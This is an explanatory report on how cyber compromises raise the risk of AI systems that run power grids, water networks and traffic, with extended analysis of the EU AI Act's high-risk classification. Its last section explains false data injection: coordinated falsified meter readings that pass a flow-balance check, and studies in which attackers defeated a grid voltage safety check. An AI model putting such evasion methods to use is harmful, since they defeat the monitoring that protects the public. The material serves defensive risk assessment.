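# Cyberattacks as risk multipliers for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure

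## What a cyber compromise changes about AI in infrastructure

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and organisations that supply electricity, water, transport and other services a society cannot do without for long. Computers have run much of this equipment for decades, opening valves, tripping circuit breakers, changing signals and reporting the results to a control room. Operators have long used statistical models alongside these computers and are now adding machine learning models, which derive their rules from past data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Some of these models forecast, some recommend actions, and some change equipment settings directly.

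An AI system in critical infrastructure can cause harm by accident, for instance when it gives bad advice because the plant has changed since its model was trained. It can also cause harm through a cyber compromise, in which an unauthorised party alters its data, model, software or commands, or makes it unavailable. The two cases need separate treatment because an attacker acts deliberately and may be able to pick the hour of highest demand, hit every site that runs the same software, and hide the effects from the people who would otherwise step in.

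### Computers that move physical things

Engineers call the computers that run infrastructure operational technology (OT). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. This includes industrial control systems, building automation systems and transport systems.

Operational technology (OT) works in loops. A sensor measures, say, the level in a tank. A controller, usually a small rugged computer, compares the reading with a target (the set point) and signals a valve or motor to correct any difference. Supervisory software collects readings from many controllers, displays them to operators and sends new set points back. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) gives the example of a railway whose control centre polls each section of line for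 the state of trains, signals and power, and can stop a train before it enters a flooded stretch.

Wyman (2017) points out in *Consider the Consequences*, an Idaho National Laboratory paper, that every command with a physical effect leaves through a controller's output. Someone watching only a pump motor could not tell whether the command came from a lawn-sprinkler timer, a refinery's network or a person closing a switch. Nor could they tell whether it came from an AI system or an intruder impersonating one.

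Office computers mainly handle information, and short interruptions usually do little harm, so staff can restart a machine or patch it the same night. In operational technology (OT), according to NIST, operators often have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, and both vendor and operator must test an update thoroughly before it is installed. OT equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office machines, and some of it lacks encryption or password protection. A lock-out that would be routine on a laptop could keep an operator from using a control in an emergency, and NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable.

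Isolation used to make up for some of these weaknesses. Plants have lost much of that isolation by adopting ordinary network technology and remote access, and AI can reduce it further. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, notes that some OT devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function.

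### Controlling a process and protecting it

Control keeps a process near its target, and protection takes over when control has failed. On a pressurised vessel, the controller adjusts a valve to hold the pressure steady, and a spring-loaded relief valve opens if the pressure still climbs too high. The relief valve has no part in running the plant efficiently, and it works whether or not the controller does.

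Safety engineers stack several such safeguards, called protection layers, so that a fault causes an accident only if it gets past all of them. In the usual stack, as Wyman describes it, the first layer is the design of the process itself (a water utility that stops using chlorine gas cannot release any). The control system is next, followed by alarms and the operators who respond to them. Hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors and controllers used only to bring the plant to a safe state. The remaining layers are devices such as relief valves and breakers, passive barriers such as dikes, and finally the emergency services.

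Operators' mistakes usually stay small because another layer of protection catches them, but an attacker can target that layer first. Wyman recalls an operator who reasonably doubted that an attacker could do more damage than he and his colleagues had already done by mistake. Three of the layers (control, alarms and the safety instrumented system) depend on computers, and Wyman warns that a single attack could disable all three where they share a network. NIST describes the older practice of keeping safety systems physically separate from other systems, and notes that some modern products combine control and safety functions.

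Many infrastructure operators do not have every layer of protection. Safety instrumented systems are found mostly in nuclear plants, refineries and hazardous chemical works, while less hazardous operations rely on the control system itself or on non-digital protections. An engineer assessing AI at a waterworks or a road junction should therefore not assume that an independent safety computer backs it up.

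*When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* (Koelemij, 2026) applies to AI a rule from process safety, that a control function should not be its own last line of protection. On this view, an AI system may optimise, advise and coordinate, but it should not be able to change shutdown logic, alter trip settings or suppress a safety function. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, offers an engineer's judgement and no data. However, the rule is much older than AI and does not depend on any estimate of how good the model is.

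### Forecasting, advising, acting

A forecasting system produces an estimate, and people or other systems decide how to respond. For example, CISA says operational technology (OT) vendors are adding models to their devices to predict changes in electrical grid frequency. Frequency is the number of cycles alternating current completes each second, and it drifts when electricity supply and demand are out of balance.

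An advisory system also recommends or prompts an action. CISA's examples include models that read data from supervisory systems, detect early signs of failing equipment and alert operators that they may need to intervene. According to Koelemij, most industrial AI still works this way, with an operator, engineer or manager making the final decision.

Some AI systems control the process directly, without waiting for a person to act. According to CISA, some modern controllers already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or holding a known safe state. Lee (2026) reports in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that electricity grids and other industrial operators are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop. Some are also exploring the use of AI agents, which plan and carry out actions by themselves, in battery,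 solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells OT security, and names no operators. The article is better evidence that operators are moving toward AI control than of how much control any of them has given to AI.

These roles differ in how directly a wrong output can cause a physical effect. Koelemij distinguishes capability, which is what a system can work out, from authority, which is what it may change. A highly capable model without authority can mislead a person but cannot change the process directly, which even a mediocre model can do if it has authority over a set point.

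AI that only advises operators also carries risk. An operator who doubts a recommendation will check it against the readings on the screen, and if an attacker has falsified those readings, both the recommendation and the check will be wrong. CISA adds that people who rely on an AI system can gradually lose the skills they need to run the equipment without it. The agencies recommend limiting active AI control without a human in the loop, and hold that large language models (the technology behind chatbots) "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. Guidance still lags behind practice. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes new or expanded material on AI and machine learning for the next edition of the institute's OT guide.

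### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Security engineers classify a compromise by whether the system loses integrity, availability or confidentiality. Integrity means that nobody has made unauthorised changes to data, software or commands. Availability means that the system works when people need it. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data it holds.

If an intruder falsifies the tank levels sent to a model that sets pumping rates at a waterworks, the data lose their integrity, and the model may drain a tank that it registers as full. If the intruder locks up the server, the model is no longer available, and staff switch to the fallback, which is the conventional automation or manual procedure that takes over from the AI system. If the intruder only copies the plant diagrams and training data, confidentiality is lost but pumping continues as before.

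That last loss is often more harmful than it looks. An attacker who wants a particular physical effect has to understand the plant, which is why Wyman would guard piping diagrams and controller files as closely as network plans. Lee describes a group that spent months mapping control loops across US infrastructure. AI adds another way for such information to leak because, as CISA notes, process data that would otherwise be short-lived can persist in a model trained on it.

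Integrity usually matters most for safety. People tend to notice when a system stops, and engineers have planned for that, but nothing prompts anyone to switch to the fallback when the system keeps running on false data. Wyman describes how an attacker could disable alarms and show operators normal-looking values. Backup servers and second control centres offer little help, because engineers designed them for equipment failure, and a backup that receives the same false readings will make the same wrong decisions. For Koelemij, the critical failure is an AI system that keeps working towards an objective somebody has corrupted, perhaps through a series of small changes that each look reasonable.

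Wyman uses a water pump as a worked example. An attacker who alters the commands can switch the motor on and off in quick succession, causing pressure surges that may burst a pipe. The burst can flood the surroundings and let contaminants into the drinking water. How far the damage spreads depends on safeguards such as a forced delay between starts or a surge tank. If the attacker had only stopped the pump, customers might have lost their supply, but the pipe would not have been exposed to these repeated surges.

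Equipment makers have long preferred missing data to bad data. *SCADA Security Basics*, a blog post by the vendor Tofino Security, observes that control devices check incoming messages and discard any that fail, even though enough discarded messages will bring the system down. Vendors offer no way to turn the checks off, reasoning that "bad information is worse than no information at all". This design preference does not defend against forged messages, because a basic error check catches a garbled message but passes a well-formed forgery, and Wyman notes that most control protocols do not authenticate commands.

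Dragos' *Stuxnet to CRASHOVERRIDE to TRISIS* examines three major attacks: Stuxnet, which destroyed uranium centrifuges in Iran; CRASHOVERRIDE, which struck Ukraine's grid in 2016; and TRISIS, which targeted the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant. Dragos concludes that in each case the attackers targeted the integrity of the process to achieve more than a shutdown. It also warns that staff may restart a process without knowing that somebody has changed it. Because the three cases were chosen for their prominence, they show that capable attackers have targeted process integrity, but not how often attackers do so.

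A loss of integrity normally endangers people more readily than a loss of availability or confidentiality. Loss of availability is the greater danger when the component that stops working is an alarm, or when the service itself keeps people alive, as electricity does in a hospital. NIST's guide appears to disagree, because it ranks the priorities of OT as safety, then availability, then integrity, then confidentiality. Much of this conflict arises because NIST is ranking what an OT environment needs overall, including continuous operation, rather than which loss most readily endangers people.

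A cyberattack can compromise integrity and availability at the same time. According to Wyman, attackers tripped breakers in Ukraine in December 2015 and cut power to nearly 225,000 people for up to six hours. The control system lost integrity because it carried out unauthorised commands, and electricity became unavailable to the public.

### Teichmann's risk multiplier

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and places strict duties on those it labels high-risk. Providers of these systems must reduce the risk until what remains, the residual risk, is acceptable. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (*European Journal of Risk Regulation*), Teichmann (2026) argues that nobody can judge residual risk without considering security. An estimate of residual risk applies to a system that behaves as its designers intended, so it no longer holds once an attacker has compromised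 the system.

Teichmann calls cybersecurity a "risk multiplier" because a breach can turn a low or moderate risk into a high or catastrophic one. His example is an AI system that controls traffic lights. Even if the design is perfectly safe, an attacker who gets in and switches the lights wrongly puts lives in danger.

The core of this argument is hard to dispute. Two cities could buy the same traffic system from the same provider and face different risks because only one keeps it on a well-guarded network. A provider's safety assessment can therefore cover only part of the risk, and the operator has to assess the rest. Teichmann likewise writes that providers must build the system securely and operators must run it securely. His account of the related law needs checking (he describes the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, as a proposal), but the argument about risk does not depend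 on it.

Teichmann uses the term "risk multipliers" inconsistently. In the abstract it refers to two EU cybersecurity laws, which presumably exist to reduce risk, but in the body of the article it refers to cyber threats and breaches. The second meaning is the useful one, though it still lacks three things an engineer would need to use it as a measure.

Calling a cyberattack a "risk multiplier" leaves open which quantity it multiplies. For AI that controls traffic lights, it could be the chance of a collision at a given junction, the number of junctions that fail together, the severity of each crash, or how long the fault lasts before someone notices. A breach might greatly increase one of these and leave the others unchanged. Some harms may not be multiples of an existing risk. If there is practically no chance of every light in a city turning green at once by accident, an attacker who makes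 it happen has added a new risk rather than increased an existing one.

Teichmann also gives no figures for how much a compromise raises the risk, only examples and the phrase "from moderate to catastrophic". The increase depends on the protection layers. For example, an intrusion that could otherwise kill people would cause queues and frustration if each junction had a separate hard-wired device that blocks conflicting green signals.

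The baseline for a risk multiplier matters as much as the multiplier's size, and it is easy to forget. Comparing a compromised AI system with the same system working properly gives a large multiplier, which shows the value of security. But attackers can also break into conventional traffic controllers, so a city deciding whether to install AI needs to know how much worse a breach would be with it than without it. Comparing the compromised AI system with a compromised conventional one shows how much risk the AI itself adds, which could be very little.

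The following steps fill these gaps in order. An assessor first establishes what the system controls, then traces how an attacker could change its behaviour and judges how likely that is. It makes sense to quantify the multiplier only after that.

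## Establish what the system controls and whether the law calls it high-risk

Before judging what an attacker could do with an AI system, an assessor has to know what the system can do to the physical process. The provider's description is a poor guide because it covers only the system's intended purpose. An intruder who takes over the system can do anything its connections allow, including sending commands that the AI does not send in normal operation.

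Under EU law, whether an AI system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. A system can therefore control a great deal without being legally high-risk, so the assessor has to answer the engineering question of what it controls separately from the legal question of how it is classified.

### Recording the system's authority

An authority record describes, ideally in one page, what an AI system can affect. It covers what the system reads, what it can change, how fast a change takes physical effect, how much equipment the system reaches, and what else fails if the system fails. It applies Koelemij's distinction between capability and authority to one installation.

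An invented company runs an AI service that schedules 400,000 home chargers for electric cars, moving most of the charging to hours when electricity is cheap. Each charger draws 6 kW, roughly as much as two or three kettles, so together they can draw 2,400 MW. The homes are on a 50 Hz grid whose operator holds enough reserve (power it can call on at very short notice) to cover a sudden loss of 1,800 MW.

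If all the chargers started at the same moment, the effect on the grid's frequency would be much like losing 2,400 MW of generation, and the reserve would fall 600 MW short. Starting 300,000 chargers, three-quarters of the total, would use up the reserve. The 2,400 MW figure is a maximum, because at any hour some cars are away, full or already charging.

The table shows the record for the charger service and, for comparison, the record for an AI model that forecasts demand on the same grid. Both systems are fictional.

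| | Charger service | Demand forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Battery levels, plug-in times, electricity prices | Past demand, weather, calendar |
| Can change | Start, stop and power setting of each charger | Nothing directly; staff use it to decide how much generation to schedule |
| Time to physical effect | Seconds | Hours, through decisions by staff |
| Equipment reached | 400,000 chargers, up to 2,400 MW | None directly; the grid's generation schedule indirectly |
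| Fails with it | Drivers' app and the company's monitoring screen, which run on the same servers | Other forecasts that use the same weather data |

For each input, the record should state whether anything else measures the same quantity. A false battery level matters less if the car uses its own measurement to prevent overcharging than if the service has the only reading.

The system's permissions determine what it can change, including things it has never changed before. The charger service may only ever have delayed charging until the early morning, but if the chargers also accept an order to start immediately, that order belongs in the record. An assessor will find it in the chargers' list of accepted commands and in the service's log-in permissions, but probably not in the provider's brochure.

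Human checks are less useful when a system's output takes effect quickly. Staff who use the demand forecast have hours to notice that it looks odd, but nobody can review an order that takes effect on hundreds of thousands of chargers within seconds. For an advisory system, the record should list the people who act on the advice and how long they have to question it.

Reach is the total that a single event could affect at once. A water company that buys the same model for forty pumping stations should record forty stations if one update or one stolen password would affect them all, even though each station has its own copy.

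The entry for what else fails when the system does is the easiest to leave out. The charger company's staff would normally spot a fault on their monitoring screen, but the screen runs on the same servers an intruder would control. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several devices or safeguards that engineers assumed would fail independently. Shared servers, networks, log-ins and data feeds are the usual places to look for one.

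### Placing the system on the Purdue model

The Purdue model, developed at Purdue University in the early 1990s, sorts an industrial site's equipment by its distance from the physical process. Level 0 is the devices that touch the process, such as sensors, motors and valves. Level 1 is the controllers, and Level 2 is the supervisory software and screens for one part of the site. Level 3 covers the whole site, including production schedules and stored process data. Levels 4 and 5 are the office networks of the site and the company. Versions of the model differ in detail, and many sites add a buffer network between Levels 3 and 4.

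Engineers use the levels to decide which computers may communicate with each other. In a well-separated site, a command from the office network at Level 4 has to pass through the levels in between before it can open a valve, and the operator can check or block it at each crossing.

An AI system should be located on the model by both the level where its software runs and the lowest level its outputs can reach. A small AI model inside a pump controller runs at Level 1 and acts on Level 0. It is close to the process but affects only one pump. The demand forecast runs at Level 4 and affects equipment only through the people who use it.

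The charger service fits the model badly, and the mismatch is worth recording. The service runs on rented servers outside any site, beyond Level 5, but sends commands over home internet connections to equipment that belongs at Levels 0 and 1. These commands don't pass through a control room or site network that could check them. An assessor who noted only where the software runs would group the service with the office computers and wrongly conclude that it is far removed from anything dangerous.

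### The AI Act's category for infrastructure

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include cybersecurity (Article 15), human oversight (Article 14) and reporting of serious incidents (Article 73). An AI system can be high-risk either because it is part of a product regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I (Article 6(1)) or because its use is listed in Annex III (Article 6(2)). For infrastructure, point 2 of Annex III covers safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and supplies of electricity, gas, heating and water.

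Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says these systems are classed as high-risk because a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity. It describes a safety component as something that directly protects the infrastructure, or people and property, but isn't necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres.

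The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interpret this narrowly. An AI system qualifies only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would injure people or damage property. The Commission accepts six functions:

- detecting dangerous situations
- detecting maintenance needs that would become dangerous if nobody met them
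- preventing harm
- controlling or limiting harm
- reducing the consequences of harm
- supervising another system that performs a safety function

Systems that only inform, support, organise or optimise are outside the category. So are systems used solely for cybersecurity, which Recital 55 also excludes.

The Commission also tells assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. But the draft does not require the backup to survive the same compromise, so an engineer should check this separately before relying on the backup.

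Whether a system is high-risk also depends on who uses it. Under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive, each member state identifies the critical entities whose services its society depends on. The Commission would treat an infrastructure AI system as high-risk only if one of these entities uses it. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out that the same system falls outside the category if any other organisation uses it. The firm calls the combined conditions a "narrow gateway".

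This condition is easier to administer than to justify on safety grounds, because leaving a pump's owner off a government list does not make the pump safer. The condition also rests on interpretation. The AI Act borrows the Directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which depends on whether an asset is necessary for an essential service, so a court could decide that only the asset matters, regardless of the owner's status.

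A provider may not know whether its customer is a critical entity, because that status can be confidential. The European Commission suggests that providers may choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that operators can demand compliance in a contract without revealing their status.

Two rules make it harder to avoid the high-risk category through design choices. Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's class, because it does not change the system's purpose. The Commission would also judge several AI components as one system if they work together towards a high-risk use. For example, a demand forecast that feeds straight into software that switches equipment is part of a larger system with much more authority than a forecast that staff read.

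An operator can make an AI system high-risk without the provider's knowledge by changing its intended purpose. According to the European Commission, anyone who does this may take on the provider's duties. A utility that connects a purchased forecasting tool to automatic controls should therefore record again what the tool is authorized to control and reassess whether the law classifies it as high-risk.

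Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a plant does more than a narrow procedural task.

### What the July 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, formally Regulation 2026/1744, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It rewrote the definition of "safety component" because legislators feared the original would classify too many systems as high-risk.

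A component meets the definition if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. Both criteria were in the original Act. The amendment adds that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks, and Recital 7 of the amendment leaves the provider to determine that purpose.

The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation and convenience. Article 6(1b), also new, overrides that exclusion for any system "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety". According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the text it adopted in June, products whose AI only assists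 users or optimises performance avoid automatic high-risk duties if their failure poses no health or safety risk.

A product may therefore be high-risk even if its provider calls it an optimiser. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the consequences of a malfunction can make a system a safety component, whatever its stated purpose.

The definition mentions danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. An optimiser whose failure could wreck a transformer without hurting anyone might therefore stay excluded under Article 6(1a).

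The draft guidelines cover only the first half of this definition. The Commission published them seven weeks before the amendment became law, and the six functions they list all belong to that half. The draft's infrastructure test therefore leaves out a system that performs none of those functions but would endanger people if it failed, although such a system now expressly qualifies under Article 6(1b). The final guidelines will have to resolve this conflict. Until then, a provider that relies on the draft alone to exclude an optimiser is taking a legal risk.

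### Dates, existing systems and the separate route for vehicles

The high-risk duties for Annex III uses, including infrastructure, apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Harmonised standards matter because the law presumes that a provider who follows them has met the corresponding requirements.

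The European Union's amended rule exempts systems already on the market or in service before the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and operators of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment ties the cut-off for existing systems to the new start dates, although the draft guidelines still give the old cut-off of 2 August 2026.

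The charger company could therefore launch its service in November 2027 and have no obligations under the high-risk rules until it made a significant design change. This exemption could last for many years because OT equipment stays in service so long. The authority record helps here too, because comparing its versions would show when an update had given the system new commands or control of more equipment.

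AI that serves as a safety component in vehicle, rail or aviation products can be high-risk under Article 6(1), but Section B of Annex I leaves most of the detailed duties to the laws for each sector. Rail law therefore sets most of the duties for an AI system that brakes a train, while one that controls traffic lights falls under Annex III. The amendment moved machinery into Section B as well. It requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028, and to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes certain aviation rules.

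As far as public reports show, the classification guidelines were not yet final in early December 2026. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the vendor Secure Privacy, and *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, report that the Commission aims to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

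Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the law firm Jones Day expects the national authorities that enforce the Act to use the guidelines as a benchmark, so operators can use the draft to predict how a regulator will think.

### Where the Commission draws the line

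Adaptive traffic lights are high-risk in the draft. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of an AI system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly. A platform that analyses the same traffic to suggest better flow, but does not trigger changes that could affect safety, is not high-risk. The Commission's distinction matches the authority record here, since the first system changes the signals and the second only informs people. Teichmann's traffic-light example is therefore high-risk in law as well as in his argument, provided that the road authority is a critical entity.

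The Commission's distinction is harder to follow for electricity. It excludes AI that forecasts energy demand, because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes AI that forecasts grid imbalances, the gaps between supply and demand, over periods such as fifteen minutes, because it sees no "direct link" between the system and potential harm. Yet the Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead both the grid's own planners and market participants, which can affect grid stability and could cause the electricity supply to malfunction.

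The imbalance forecast shows how much the classification depends on the word "directly". In the Commission's chain of events, a bad forecast leads people to make bad decisions, which destabilise the grid, and the link is indirect because people make those decisions. That fairly describes an accident, but human checks offer much less protection if an attacker has falsified the readings too.

The Commission's other electricity examples are difficult to reconcile. An AI system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown. A system that detects anomalies and warns the control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk, because the Commission considers it one precaution among several that only gives operators more options. The same software could plausibly fit either description. The Commission also relies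 here on the operator's role, although it says elsewhere that human involvement does not change the classification. The best explanation may be that the classification depends on how essential the warning is, and a provider near this boundary should document its assessment of that.

The draft treats security systems oddly. It excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, yet it lists cameras, radar and drone controls that guard the perimeter of electricity sites as high-risk. It does not count an AI system that monitors the same site's network for intruders as high-risk, even though someone trying to cause a blackout might gain more from disabling that system than from disabling the cameras.

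### Systems that become dangerous only under attack

Classification by intended purpose misses some systems whose danger comes mainly from attackers. In ordinary use, an imbalance forecast is often slightly wrong, and the grid's reserve covers the difference. An intruder could leave the forecast accurate for months and then falsify it in the winter hour when the grid has the least spare capacity. The system's legal class under the draft is the same in both cases because its intended purpose is the same.

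The AI Act's cybersecurity duties apply to high-risk systems, so if a system is harmless until someone breaches it, its provider may have no duty under that Act to prevent the breach. Other EU cybersecurity laws may still apply to the product or the operator, but they do not require the provider to show that the AI itself remains acceptably safe.

The Act recognises "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the European Commission treats as outside a system's intended purpose by definition. Such misuse does little to make a system high-risk, but a provider must consider it when managing the risks of a system that is already high-risk.

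Article 6(1b) closes part of this gap because its test is what happens when a system fails. Whether a cyber compromise counts as "failure or malfunctioning" is open to argument. The hijacked charger service might run as designed while carrying out forged orders, so the provider could say that nothing had malfunctioned. The better view is that a system which starts chargers without authority is malfunctioning, whatever the cause. The draft's exclusion for damage by third parties does not undermine this view, since it concerns components built to prevent such damage, not those through which outsiders could cause it.

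An assessor can often avoid the dispute over whether Article 6(1b) covers attacks by asking whether an ordinary fault could produce the same output. For example, a bad software update or a wrong clock could start 300,000 chargers at once. If that would endanger people, Article 6(1b) already applies because of the accident. This test does not resolve cases where the harm requires intent, such as a series of small false forecasts that would almost never occur in the right order by accident.

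It is also unclear how probable or direct the danger must be. Article 6(1b) requires that a failure "would" endanger health and safety, a stricter test than "could". But it does not contain the word "directly", which the Commission relies on to exclude imbalance forecasts. Providers can also argue that an unintended danger is not enough, because Annex III still refers to systems intended for use as safety components. That argument would leave Article 6(1b) with little effect on infrastructure, although the amendment applies its new rules to the whole Regulation.

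There is still a good case for keeping the category narrow. Almost any connected computer can help an attacker, including the office email server, so a test based on what a skilled intruder might achieve would cover nearly everything a utility owns. High-risk duties take money and skilled staff, which a small water company may need more urgently for basic network security. The duties would also apply only to AI, so the AI Act would not cover a conventional timer that switched the same 400,000 chargers, even though an attacker could do just as much damage with it.

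These arguments support a narrow legal category better than they support the draft's boundary. As a compromise, a regulator could define the category by reach, including systems that can change the state of more equipment at once than the infrastructure can absorb. That would cover the charger service but not the email server or most forecasting systems. An operator can already apply this test using the authority record, whatever the law requires.

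### Classifying the charger service both ways

The system's purpose is the first argument against high-risk status. The company sells cheaper and more convenient charging, which looks like the optimisation and convenience that Article 6(1a) excludes. It does not offer to protect the grid, because the grid operator keeps reserve and automatic protection for that. The company may also not be a critical entity. On the Commission's reading, that alone would rule out high-risk status, whether the company controlled 400,000 chargers or four million.

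The service's effect on the grid supports classifying it as high-risk. The European Commission counts demand response (paying customers to shift their use) and aggregation (managing many small users or producers as one) as part of electricity supply, so the company works in a listed sector. It also meets the critical-entity condition if its member state has identified it as one. The service switches equipment, which makes it more like the adaptive traffic lights than the demand forecast. A malfunction could add 2,400 MW of demand to a grid with reserve for 1,800 MW. If that would put people in danger, Article 6(1b) overrides the exclusion for optimisers.

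The weakest step in this second case is the inference that a shortage of reserve would endanger people. Running out of reserve does not necessarily cause a blackout, because grids have further automatic defences, including disconnecting some customers to keep power on for the rest. But disconnection can itself endanger people who depend on electrical medical equipment. A provider cannot properly apply Article 6(1b) without estimating how far the disturbance would spread and who would lose power.

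If the company is a critical entity and that estimate shows a real danger to people, the service is probably high-risk under the amended law. If the company is not a critical entity, the draft guidelines exclude the service, though a court might rule otherwise. The answer could also change if the company started selling the chargers' flexibility to the grid operator as emergency support, because protecting the grid would then become part of the intended purpose.

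The product route is unlikely to change this. A home charger with a wireless link may count as radio equipment, which Annex I covers. But under the new Article 6(1c), a product does not become high-risk if it needs an independent assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

National authorities also remain responsible for supervising infrastructure systems, even where one company supplies both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The EU's AI Office supervises many such combinations, but the amendment exempts the uses in point 2 of Annex III from its supervision. The charger company would therefore need to explain its reasoning to a national regulator. A file containing the authority record, both readings and the estimate of harm would support its case better than simply stating that the service is an optimiser.

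### The United States has guidance but no equivalent category

US federal law has no general category of high-risk AI in infrastructure. Some sectors, including the bulk electricity system, have binding security rules, but these apply to equipment whether or not it uses AI. The nearest counterpart specific to AI is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary, general method for finding and managing the risks of AI systems. NIST is adapting it for infrastructure.

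*Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page NIST concept note dated 7 April, describes what that adaptation should contain. The profile would point operators to suitable risk management practices and help them state their requirements to developers and suppliers. It would cover old equipment, predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and rigorous testing. Sheh and Stanley also call for more attention to adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to deliberate manipulation, at every stage of a system's life.

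The note's examples include systems that the EU category leaves out. Some are AI agents that respond to cyber incidents, which the EU guidelines would exclude as cybersecurity tools. Others are optimisation systems, which should "degrade gracefully" in bad conditions and alert human supervisors. Under this approach, nobody has to prove that the charger service is a safety component before asking how it would behave under attack.

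The profile is broad but voluntary. The concept note contains no thresholds, tests or deadlines, and when it appeared NIST was still inviting operators and suppliers to join a group that would give feedback on the profile. A US charger company could ignore the finished profile without breaking any law on AI, unless a customer or regulator required it in a contract or rule. A European company whose system falls outside Annex III is in much the same position, but could use the profile to decide what to demand of its supplier.

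## Trace how an attacker could change what the system does

The authority record sets the outer limit of what a compromised system can do. To find how an attacker could compromise the system, an assessor can then follow one decision from the sensor that measures the process to the command that changes it. At each point, the assessor asks what an attacker could alter, what access that would take, how the system would then behave and what evidence would remain.

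An attacker can either corrupt the information a system acts on or override its orders. *AdaptoNet* (Elias, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for electricity grids. False measurements cause the control software to make a wrong decision, while forged commands change the equipment directly, regardless of the software's decision. AI differs from conventional automation mainly in how it uses information, so most of the research covers attacks that corrupt that information.

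### Measurements

An attacker must control the sensor, the network link or a computer that relays the reading to falsify a measurement. Assessors easily overlook the relays, such as the manufacturer's cloud service that often passes solar panel readings to the grid company. The AI software is unaltered and works as designed on false data, so inspecting it won't reveal the attack. The evidence is in the process data, where another instrument's readings may eventually contradict the false ones.

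Operators already use software to check for such disagreements. Suppose a water main splits into two branches, with a flow meter on each of the three pipes. The flow into the main must equal the total flow out of the branches, so the software subtracts both branch readings from the main reading and raises an alarm if the result is more than 3 litres per second above or below zero.

| Litres per second | Main | Branch A | Branch B | Main − A − B | Alarm |
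|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flows | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 | No |
| One false reading | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Two coordinated false readings | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 | No |

The attacker wants the system to register a shortage in branch B. Lowering only branch B's reading by 20 litres leaves that water unaccounted for and sets off the alarm. If the attacker also raises branch A's reading by 20 litres, the total balances again, and an AI system that sets the valves will take water from A and send it to B, which already had enough.

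This attack is called false data injection. The check tests only whether the readings are consistent with each other, so any set of errors passes if the errors obey the same equation as the real flows. The attacker has to know the equation and control enough of the meters. An additional meter on branch B that the attacker couldn't control would expose the false readings.

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested the idea on a simulated local electricity network with 26 solar installations. A safety check approved requests for groups of installations to export more power if a model of the network predicted acceptable voltages. On untampered data, the check would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests. When Xia gave an attacker control of all the solar readings and full knowledge of the network model, the check approved 95% of the unsafe requests. In the median case, the largest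 change to any reported voltage was 0.53%, and the standard tests for bad data barely reacted because the network had few other instruments to check the solar readings against.

Reading the same sensors again made almost no difference, since the attacker could falsify the second reading too. An attacker who controlled only the installations making the request did much worse, getting 39% of unsafe requests approved. Xia also chose requests that would leave the network close to its voltage limit, so dangerous approvals should be less common on a network with a wider voltage margin.

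An attacker can also block readings instead of falsifying them, and flooding a network link with traffic may be enough to do this. Elias and colleagues simulated an attacker who disconnects a power line and blocks readings from the 10% of the grid's connection points nearest to it. They tested a neural network (a model built from many simple adjustable calculations) that detects line outages. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed outages and false alarms, dropped from 89–99% to below 12% on four test grids.

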